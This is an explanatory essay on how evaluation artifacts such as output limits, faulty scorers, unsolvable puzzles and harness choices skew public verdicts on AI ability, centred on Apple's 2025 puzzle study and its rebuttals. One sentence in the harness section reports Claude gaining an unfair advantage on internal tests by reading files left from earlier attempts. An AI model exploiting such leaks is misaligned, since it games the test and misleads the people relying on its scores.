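# How flaws in AI evaluations become public verdicts on what AI can do

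## From a test run to a statement about what AI can do

In an AI evaluation, people give a model a set of tasks and score its output. Most public evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that different groups can test different models on the same tasks. Companies quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, and researchers cite them when they argue about what language models can do. The EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues noted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

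The way people build, run or mark a test can change the score even when the ability being tested is the same. A feature of the test that has this effect is an evaluation artifact. Artifacts do the most damage when they contribute to a verdict, meaning a general public statement about what AI can or cannot do. For example, many readers took Apple's 2025 puzzle study to show that AI models cannot reason, but critics then attributed part of the result to output limits and unsolvable puzzles. Other tests have made models look better than they were.

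Following a single question is the easiest way to see where artifacts get in. One problem in PHYBench, a set of physics problems that runs up to Olympiad difficulty, has three identical balls touching each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres and a fourth identical ball on top. Each ball weighs P, and the problem asks for the tension in the rope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is correct, but scored zero. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the case. The team, based mainly at Yale, had asked physicists to find out why strong models did so badly on six physics benchmarks.

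### The task, the prompt and the harness

Someone first has to write the task and a reference answer. The rope problem is sound, but many test items are not. Some are unsolvable instances, which have no correct answer because the puzzle has no solution or the question lacks needed information. These make every model look weaker. Contamination, which is exposure to the test's questions or answers during training, makes a model look stronger, and it is a risk whenever the questions come from published exercises.

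The evaluator then gives the model the task in a prompt, and awkward wording can hide an ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. They also measured directly which sentence the models treated as more probable. The direct measurement often gave better results, so the question had partly tested skill at answering questions about grammar. A prompt can also make a model look more capable than it is. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt until the score goes up, and then reports the score on those same items, has fitted the prompt to the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, ranks this among the most common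 and consequential mistakes in the field.

The model runs inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, its memory and what it sees at each step. For the rope problem, the harness may be a short script. For an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself with tools, the harness has a large effect on the result. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The team that runs it first reported a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the same team, reports 78% for the same model in a different harness.

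Which harness works better can depend on the model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did almost ten points worse in the harness that suited its successor. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses across seven models and found no consistent leader. It also notes that few published comparisons include a rerun with nothing changed, without which nobody can tell how much of a gap is ordinary variation. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, across many benchmarks, the choice of model moves scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. A poor harness will therefore probably not make the best model look like the worst, but it can make a single absolute score badly misleading. A harness that leaks information inflates the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading files left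 over from earlier attempts.

### The output limit

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may write in one response, partly to control cost. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and in many tests this reasoning counts towards the limit.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual mistake. An evaluator copies a limit from an older test, where it was ample, but the model reaches it halfway through its working. It gives no answer, so the attempt scores zero. A model that had resolved every force in the rope problem and needed one more line would get the same mark as a model that couldn't do any mechanics.

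Test settings can greatly affect how many answers a model completes. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of the answers, and accuracy was 51.55%. Scores did not come close to levelling off until the limit was 512 tokens. In *Same question, different history* (2026), one reasoning model gave complete answers in only about 23% of cases with deliberation switched on, compared with about 95% with it switched off.

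AI agents need very large token budgets for long tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's capability.

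### The scorer

The scorer is the program, model or person that marks an answer right or wrong. PHYBench's scorer is a program that compares the model's expression with the reference expression. The reference answer to the rope problem is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer, P/(3√6), by √6 gives the same expression, but the program gave the model no credit.

A false failure is a sound answer marked wrong, and a false pass is an unsound answer marked right. False failures make a model look weaker and false passes make it look stronger, and fixing one can easily cause the other. Strict rules reject good answers. Anthropic says CORE-Bench at first penalised "96.12" because the expected value began 96.124991. Loose rules let bad answers through. The CORE-Bench team mentions that TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, once counted empty responses as successes. Using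 a language model as the scorer does not remove the problem. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 maths judgments from each of several models. Google's Gemma-2-27b had a false-pass rate of 15%, with every error involving units, while OpenAI's GPT-4o produced no false passes but a fairly high rate of false failures.

False failures matter more as models improve. A scorer that rejects correct answers to a very hard question doesn't affect scores while no model can answer it. When the CORE-Bench team built its test, the best agents scored around 20% and the test's faults were barely noticeable. By the time an agent reached 78%, those faults accounted for most of its remaining failures. After the team marked eight more answers correct and dropped one task whose data had vanished from the web, the score rose to 95%.

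GPT-5.6-Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after Ansari and colleagues replaced the scorer and excluded 13 flawed questions out of 100. Across PHYBench and two similar benchmarks, their experts attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the scorer or the question. However, on these benchmarks the experts examined only questions where GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. They did not check for false passes, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

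### Averages and all-or-nothing scoring

Someone then has to choose how to combine the mark for the rope problem with the marks for the other questions. Ansari and colleagues gave each model four attempts per question. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected average over the attempts was 78.7%, and it solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four attempts. Both figures are true, but a company that published only the higher one would make its model look more dependable than it is.

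An evaluator could also require success on every attempt. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

The same arithmetic governs all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit unless every step or character is correct. Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p multiplied by itself L times:

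P(whole answer right) = p^L

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 255 steps | 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 97% | 90% |

(The two larger step counts are the shortest solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, with eight and ten disks.) A model that makes an error once in a thousand steps fails the longest task nearly two times in three. On a chart this can look like a collapse, though the model is equally reliable per step on short and long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the task length at which a model succeeds with probability s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that length is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point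 makes it ten times longer.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. Real models break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an open model from China's Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per step dropped as the conversation grew, and dropped further when the researchers planted errors in earlier turns. The planted errors did not hurt models that reasoned before answering. Actual success rates can therefore fall faster than p^L, or more slowly where a model checks its own work.

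All-or-nothing scoring is still legitimate, because some tasks, such as writing a program that runs or sending a payment, are of no use unless they are fully completed. But the score measures reliability over a whole chain of steps, and a reader who takes it as a measure of understanding will underestimate the model.

### From the chart to the headline

Charting results involves further choices, such as which token budget to show. AISI plotted how the length of hacking tasks that models can manage grew over a year of releases. The trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Anyone shown only the smaller-budget line would underestimate the rate of progress.

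Next, whoever writes the abstract or launch post gives the score a name such as "reasoning" or "physics". If the test measures the ability it is named after, it has what psychological testing calls construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. For example, they consider GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but want more clarity when its scores are interpreted as measuring "logical reasoning". Interpreting a score this broadly makes a model look stronger or weaker, depending on whether the score is high or low. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the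 capability itself.

Qualifications tend to get lost in the headline, which comes last. AISI wrote that fixed budgets "can systematically underestimate" what agents are able to do, especially newer ones. It added that on HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in its headline that AISI had found that standard benchmarks "systematically underestimate" agents. Omitting "can" left no room for exceptions and made agents in general look more underrated than AISI had found.

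### "Did not" and "cannot"

A zero on the rope problem means that a model did not get credit in one test. "The model cannot do mechanics" is a much larger claim. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well someone does on an occasion, from competence, what they could do under ideal conditions. A student can do well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models use this distinction almost entirely to doubt the models' successes, while taking their failures at face value.

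*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes inferring from a failure that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the model having it. The rule is reasonable, but anyone can think up an excuse for any failure. Evaluators can test a proposed explanation by raising the output limit, repairing the scorer or rewording the prompt, then running the task again. If the score doesn't change and nobody can find another obstacle, the failure starts to count as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic suggests treating a leading model's failure on all of a hundred attempts as a warning sign, because the task is more often broken than the model incapable.

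Finding a flaw in a test does not show the opposite of its conclusion. If a scorer rejected correct answers, we lose a reason to believe that models are bad at physics, but we don't gain a reason to believe that they are good at it until someone marks the answers again. When Ansari and colleagues did this for CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5% on the questions they kept. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 17.7% to 54.6% after the same repairs. Both original scores were far too low, but only GPT-5.6-Sol was close to mastering the questions. Even its 87.5% applies only to well-posed problems with a definite final answer, which make up part of physics. Similarly, a high score is worthless as evidence if the questions leaked, but the model may still be able to do the work.

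## Apple's puzzle study: output limits and river crossings with no solution

In June 2025 six Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models solved small versions of four puzzles but failed every attempt at larger ones. They suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics soon replied that some of the puzzles needed answers longer than the output limit and that others had no solution. Both objections are correct for the largest puzzles, but the models had already failed on smaller ones.

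Apple's team chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, while the models did worse. One possible reason is that the 2024 questions had leaked into the models' training data. The team could also make a puzzle harder in small steps without changing its rules.

### The puzzles and the results

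The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends along a line. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

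The main comparison was between models that reason at length and near-identical models that don't. Apple ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and set DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying design but no long reasoning. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller relative of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator then played out the moves in the model's answer. The scoring was all-or-nothing, so a single illegal move meant a zero, although a Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest one. (Zero successes in 25 attempts still leaves room for a true success rate of up to about 11%.)

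On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. In one transcript, Claude found the three-move solution for two disks and then went over it six more times. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, which Apple called a collapse.

Two further results made it look as if difficulty alone did not explain the collapse. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but close to the point of collapse they began to write less, with most of their token budget unused. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. Apple also put a complete method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and the collapse came at about the same number of disks. The team found this surprising because working out a method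 should take more effort than carrying one out.

### How many tokens a Hanoi solution needs

To free the largest of N disks, the player has to move the N − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the other N − 1 have to move again, onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 moves for N disks. Apple asked for each move as three numbers in brackets (the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to), which takes about ten tokens.

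| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 206 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

The first version of Apple's paper included Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 15 or more disks. No model with a 64,000-token limit could have listed all the moves for those, however well it understood the puzzle. Apple removed everything above 12 disks when it revised the paper. Even 12 disks can exceed the limit, because the prompt required models to write out the complete list of moves for any solution they considered while reasoning, and one draft plus the final answer would take about 82,000 tokens.

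However, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. A model could write the eight-disk solution 25 times within the output limit, so the limit alone cannot explain failures at eight or nine disks.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to Apple, at first argued that output limits could explain the collapse. Lawsen worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and listed the AI model Claude Opus as first author. Opus and Lawsen assumed that Apple's format made models write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step, so the token count would grow with the square of the number of moves, roughly 5 × (2^N − 1)² for N disks. They calculated that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 would run out of tokens at seven or eight disks, which is where Apple saw the collapse.

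But Apple's prompt asked for one complete list in the final answer, not a new list after each move. The formula also gives about 80,600 tokens for seven disks, which is over the limit, yet the models Apple tested succeeded on more than half of their attempts at towers needing roughly a hundred moves. A revised version of the comment assumes ten tokens per move and a single list, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. According to the revision itself, the collapse comes earlier. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, published in October 2025 after the correction, still repeats the claim that tokens grow with the square of the number of moves.

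After the correction, Lawsen argued that models may stop because they expect the answer to be too long, rather than because they reach an actual limit. The evidence was a screenshot posted on Twitter, in which a model described the pattern and wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". In *On Illusion of Thinking*, the blogger msukhareva objected that this was a single output, and that the person who posted it did not expect early stopping to explain the whole drop.

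Apple's record of where the models went wrong is a better reason to doubt that output limits explain the failures. A model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list. Apple found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A perceived limit might explain the shorter reasoning, but it is a poor explanation for an illegal move a few hundred tokens into an answer.

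### Small errors over many moves

A better rival explanation is that the models knew how to solve the puzzles but made mistakes carrying out the steps. If so, the p^L formula would apply, with p as the accuracy per move. Opus and Lawsen applied the formula to tokens instead. For 10,000 tokens, 99.99% accuracy on each gives about a 37% chance of a perfect answer, and 99.9% gives less than 0.005%. As msukhareva pointed out, they had no evidence for either accuracy figure or for the assumption that errors are independent. Apple's data allow a rough test of the explanation.

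If p is constant, the first error comes after 1/(1 − p) moves on average, whatever the length of the puzzle. A first error around move 100 therefore suggests that p is about 99%. At that rate, a model would solve the ten-disk puzzle about three times in 100,000. Apple stressed that the first error came only a tenth of the way through the ten-disk solution. That is good evidence that the output limit didn't cause the error, but it is also what we would expect from a model that makes an error about every hundred moves.

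Apple also noted that a model sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks yet got past move 100 with ten, and took this as a sign that models apply their strategy inconsistently. But chance alone would sometimes make a model fail sooner on the larger puzzle. If it had a 99% chance of getting each move right, about 39% of attempts would go wrong in the first 50 moves and about 37% would get past the first 100.

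The simple formula is less accurate for short puzzles. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, whereas a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve that puzzle only 73% of the time. To solve it 95% of the time, a model needs about 99.8% accuracy per move. At that rate it should also solve eight disks about two times in three, but Apple found almost no correct solutions in Claude's reasoning from eight disks upwards. The error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew, much as Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total task.

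Apple's revised paper tests one possible source of slips. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each option, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, and slightly sooner. It failed at eight disks, a size at which it had solved 18.2% of attempts with random picking. Apple concluded that random picking was not the main cause. That seems right, but the test doesn't rule out accumulating errors in general, since a model's most probable token can also be wrong. The comparison also provides limited evidence, because Hanoi has one starting position per size and a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer each time, so many attempts tell us little more than one.

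A later study, *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026), gave stronger evidence for the error explanation. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk tower. They numbered the disks in a random order so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. The prompt also explained how to choose the disk for each move: write the move's number in binary and count from the right to the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Although the models didn't have to discover a method, their accuracy still collapsed as c increased.

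Raju and Netrapalli found that the independent-error formula fitted their data badly. In their own model, small errors accumulate in attention, the mechanism by which a language model picks out the relevant parts of the preceding text. The output goes wrong only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and q, the number of different ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With q set to 2 it simplifies to

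accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

If both formulas are set to give 50% accuracy at 100 moves, the independent-error formula gives 81% at 31 moves and 17% at 255, while the threshold formula gives 99.9% and 10%. Under the threshold formula, a model can look flawless on short puzzles and fail most long ones without any change in how it works. This is closer to Apple's results, though neither formula reaches zero at eight disks.

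Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, the formula described the results well in nearly every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked again once the prompt forced the model to use one fixed procedure. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit the results even if the explanation behind it is wrong, so the account of attention errors remains a hypothesis. The experiment shows that a collapse of this shape can happen when the model is told exactly which disk to move.

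If the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, supplying the method, as Apple did in one test, would not have helped, and they would have kept making errors at the same rate. After a critic raised a similar objection, Apple repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again the supplied method did not help. But the pseudocode for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs up at dead ends. Carrying it out by hand may be no easier than solving the puzzle from scratch, so the second test is weaker than the first.

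### Why six pairs cannot cross

Apple's study used a two-seat boat for River Crossing puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for those with more. Six or more pairs can never cross in a three-seat boat.

With six pairs, the agents cannot all cross at once, so at some point there must be agents on both banks. From then on, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. To keep the pairs together, a crossing must carry equal numbers of actors and agents, which in a three-seat boat means one pair. Bringing the boat back also takes one pair, so these trips make no progress.

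Only the first and last crossings of this phase can make progress. The first can bring at most three agents over, making three complete pairs on the far bank. One pair then takes the boat back, leaving two. To end the phase, all the agents still on the near bank have to cross together, and the boat holds three. This works for at most five pairs, the two that stayed and three more. With six pairs, four agents would have to cross together, one more than the boat can hold.

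*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a boat with k seats can get up to 2k − 1 pairs across the river when k is two or three, and any number of pairs when k is four or more.

Apple scored every attempt at the impossible crossings as a failure. Opus and Lawsen observed that a model that correctly answered "no solution exists" would have received a zero, though they gave no example of a model doing so. Those zeros are worthless as evidence about reasoning, and Apple's revised paper leaves them out. Apple explains the omission indirectly, saying that with six or more pairs the best boat has four seats, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable as a test of planning. Apple does not plainly admit in the revision that the original puzzles were impossible.

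The unsolvable crossings also don't explain most of the drop in accuracy, because the models' accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, which take up a tiny part of the token budget. A model that got each crossing right 99% of the time would solve it in about nine attempts out of ten. Claude typically made its first mistake on the fourth crossing, which is too early for an output limit or a slow build-up of slips to explain.

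In one of Claude's transcripts, for a puzzle with just two pairs, Claude rejected legal positions as violations of the rule, then missed a real violation on its third crossing and declared its answer correct. It failed even though Apple's prompt included a complete solution to the two-pair puzzle as an example of how to format an answer. This is a single transcript that Apple selected, but it is the clearest sign in the paper of a model failing to apply a rule it had been given.

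Opus and Lawsen had a different explanation for why models could make a hundred Hanoi moves but fail within five river crossings. They argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty because in Hanoi the next move follows mechanically from the position, whereas River Crossing requires a search among many options. Apple answered that an 11-move crossing has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Hanoi solution. But a model that knows the Hanoi method doesn't need to search, so the critics' argument is stronger. Searching under constraints is a kind of reasoning, though, so their explanation suggests that the models failed at reasoning on River Crossing and mostly at something else on Hanoi.

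### A program for 15 disks

Opus and Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. The full list would take about 328,000 tokens, but the models finished in under 5,000. Opus and Lawsen report "very high accuracy" without giving figures, and say in a footnote that they could not afford enough trials for a strong statistical sample.

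A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi works for any number of disks, so if a model that can write one fails at 15 disks, the cause isn't that it has no idea how the puzzle works. But the model may not have worked out the method itself. Such programs are common on the web, and msukhareva considers it almost certain that the models were recalling one. Shojaee and colleagues likewise say that standard solutions are probably in the training data. Writing the program also doesn't show that a model could make thousands of correct moves itself, since the computer running the program would make them.

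Apple's reply treats the request for a program as a request to use tools. It compares the critics to a student who complains about having to do integrals by hand in an exam when software could do them. The teacher already has the answer and is testing whether the student understands the method. This is a fair defence of making models write out the moves, but the analogy is imperfect because the models in Lawsen's test wrote the program themselves and didn't need to run anything. A student who wrote correct integration software from scratch in an exam would also have shown considerable understanding of the method.

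If models remember how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, then solving a small tower or failing on a tall one is only weak evidence of whether they can devise a method. To test that ability, an evaluator would need a puzzle with new rules, and could then ask for both a program and a list of moves. A correct program with a faulty list would suggest that the model had trouble carrying out the method. If both were wrong, the model probably never had a method.

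### Shorter requests and solvable crossings

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council reran the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. If actual or perceived output limits had caused the collapse, these shorter requests should have prevented it.

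Even with the job split into stages, success fell as disks were added, and from about eight disks the model failed consistently. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that part of the trouble lies in the model's reasoning and not in the length of the answer. The experiment is strong evidence that the output limit does not explain this model's failures. It is weaker evidence against accumulating errors, because the model still has to get all 255 moves right to solve the eight-disk puzzle, and one bad move in any stage ruins the attempt.

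The team also had two copies of the model take turns and share a memory of the moves so far. This worked less well, and problems appeared with as few as four disks. The pair would often exchange legal moves indefinitely without getting closer to the goal, which looks more like a failure to maintain a plan than an occasional slip.

The rerun also bears on the drop in reasoning that Apple observed. When each request called for only a short answer, the model still used fewer tokens per request once the tower was too tall for it, so avoiding long answers can't be the whole explanation. But two copies working together kept using tokens on puzzles they never solved. The drop therefore seems to depend on how the evaluator sets up the task, which counts against Apple's description of it as a fundamental limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues read low token use as a sign that the model has recognised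 a puzzle as hopeless, but a token count can't show that.

The River Crossing results were very different. The team tested only solvable combinations of pairs and boat size, with two to 100 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two-seat or four-seat boats, and reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It struggled most with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat.

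The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because a four-seat boat makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, so nobody is ever separated from their agent and the rule that makes the puzzle hard never applies. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. Completing them without a mistake is good evidence that the model can carry out a long procedure, and it shows that length alone doesn't make the model fail. It shows little about the model's ability to search for a solution. The three-seat cases test that ability, and the model often failed them although a solution existed.

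The easy two-seat cases may be more damaging to Apple's conclusion. A two-seat boat can get at most three pairs across the river, so these cases probably include the same 11-crossing puzzle on which the models Apple tested had collapsed. If so, the failure that no flaw in the test explains was a weakness of particular models that another reasoning model from the same year didn't share.

### Longer chains

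Sinha and colleagues tried to measure execution separately from planning. They argue that the models Apple tested must have known the plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. The argument does not apply to River Crossing, where the mistakes came almost at once. In a further version of their running-total task, they measured the longest list of numbers that each model could add up correctly in one response at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, xAI's Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not get beyond six.

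A gap that wide between models released within months of each other is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier at a few hundred steps. But adding is easier than Hanoi in one important way, because numbers can be added in any order and in separate batches, while each Hanoi move depends on all the moves before it.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) returned to the Tower of Hanoi, with 20 disks. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and the system completed it without a mistake. It asked a model for one move at a time, took votes among repeated answers and threw out answers that looked suspect. Voting greatly reduces errors. Suppose a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, which would mean about a thousand mistakes over a million moves. If the system asks five times and takes the majority, the vote can fail only when at least three answers are wrong. If errors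 are independent, that happens about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of a perfect million-move run is about 99%.

The model relied on its harness, software that split up the task and corrected errors by voting, so the result does not show that a model can make a million moves unaided. But the errors must have been rare and scattered enough for voting to remove them, because if the model had consistently misunderstood some positions, its wrong answers would have matched and won the vote. The paper leaves the question of whether the model is "really" reasoning to philosophers.

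In 2026, researchers still disagreed about what these puzzles measure. *LEAD* (2026) includes the best strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping in every prompt and studies only how well models carry it out. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to Apple's approach. It raises the difficulty step by step and uses the point where performance collapses to tell real algorithmic reasoning from brittle pattern-matching. The results of Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the collapse point alone cannot distinguish the two, because performance also collapses when the prompt supplies the algorithm.

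### What survives

Apple's measurements are sound for Hanoi towers of up to about 11 disks and for crossings of up to five pairs. Reasoning models from early 2025 were unreliable at long exact sequences, even when they were given the method. This matters to anyone who wants a model to carry out a long procedure without checks. But on the Tower of Hanoi, the evidence suggests that the models failed more because they made errors carrying out the method than because they didn't know it. Apple did not separate these two causes well enough to support a conclusion about reasoning in general.

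The early failures on River Crossing are better evidence for Apple's view, because they happened on short, solvable puzzles and none of the objections to the study explains them. But they involve one puzzle and a handful of models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved many instances of that puzzle a few months later.

Lawsen's comment was right about the impossible crossings and about towers of 13 disks or more, but wrong that these faults accounted for most of Apple's findings. Even the later experiments by Raju and Netrapalli used models from 2025, so they cannot show where today's models would fail, or whether they would fail for the same reason.

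## How the press and commentators reported Apple's study and its rebuttal

Apple's paper and Lawsen's comment each contained a sound finding and a conclusion that went too far. Reporters and commentators covered both within about two weeks in June 2025, and mostly passed on the conclusions. The main events ran as follows:

- 7 June: Apple's paper appears online.
- 8 June: A user of the social network X called @scaling01 posts results from a rerun of the Tower of Hanoi, including the screenshot that Lawsen later cited.
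- 9 June: MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) is among the first news stories. (WWDC is Apple's yearly conference for developers.)
- 10 June: Lawsen's comment bears this date.
- 11 June: Ars Technica, in *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly “reason” through problems*, quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models. Marcus's newsletter has already called the results "pretty devastating", and a Guardian version follows.
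- 13 June: News sites begin to report Lawsen's comment as a rebuttal.
- By 15 June: Marcus has published a reply to seven objections.
- By 16 June: Lawsen has explained that the comment was meant as a joke.

Lawsen also revised the comment but left it dated 10 June. The revision probably came after 13 June, because stories from that day quote a sentence the comment no longer contains.

### From four puzzles to "AI"

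Many of the early stories rest on one sentence in Apple's abstract. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that, in experiments "across diverse puzzles", "frontier LRMs [large reasoning models] face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". The collapse they reported was in accuracy on puzzles above a certain size.

Security Magazine's headline, *Advanced AI Experiences “Complete Accuracy Collapse” When Given Complex Problems* (2025), kept the study's alarming phrase but left out the puzzles and changed "frontier LRMs" to "advanced AI". Digital Watch's headline, *Apple study finds AI fails on complex tasks*, was broader still and could cover any AI and any hard task, although the article added that the models performed well at low and medium difficulty. Live Science dropped the word "accuracy" and wrote that reasoning models "undergo total collapse when tasks get too complex", even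 though a model that scores zero on a ten-disk puzzle can still solve one with five disks.

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported in its headline that puzzles broke advanced AI models. That headline was about as long as those that left out the puzzles, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

The bigger change was that some coverage turned the models' failure on large puzzles into a claim that they don't reason. Apple's abstract ends by "raising crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", and the conclusion states that the models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". MacRumors wrote in its opening sentence that the limitations "suggest these systems aren't truly reasoning at all". Ruben Hassid, who makes a tool for writing LinkedIn posts, expressed no doubt, declaring in a post quoted by the technology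 site VentureBeat that Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". But Apple had found that the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts on medium-sized puzzles. Ars Technica's headline used the phrase "challenges whether", which was much closer to the abstract.

Press coverage also named models that Apple had not tested. Apple tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but Live Science gave the larger o3 as its example of a reasoning model and MacRumors mentioned o1. VentureBeat said the paper was about models "such as" OpenAI's o series and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apple had tested no Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later solved many of the river crossings with ease. The confusion is understandable, since the paper's introduction names o1, o3 and a Gemini model as examples of reasoning models, but a reader could easily have believed that Apple had found a failure in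 models it never ran.

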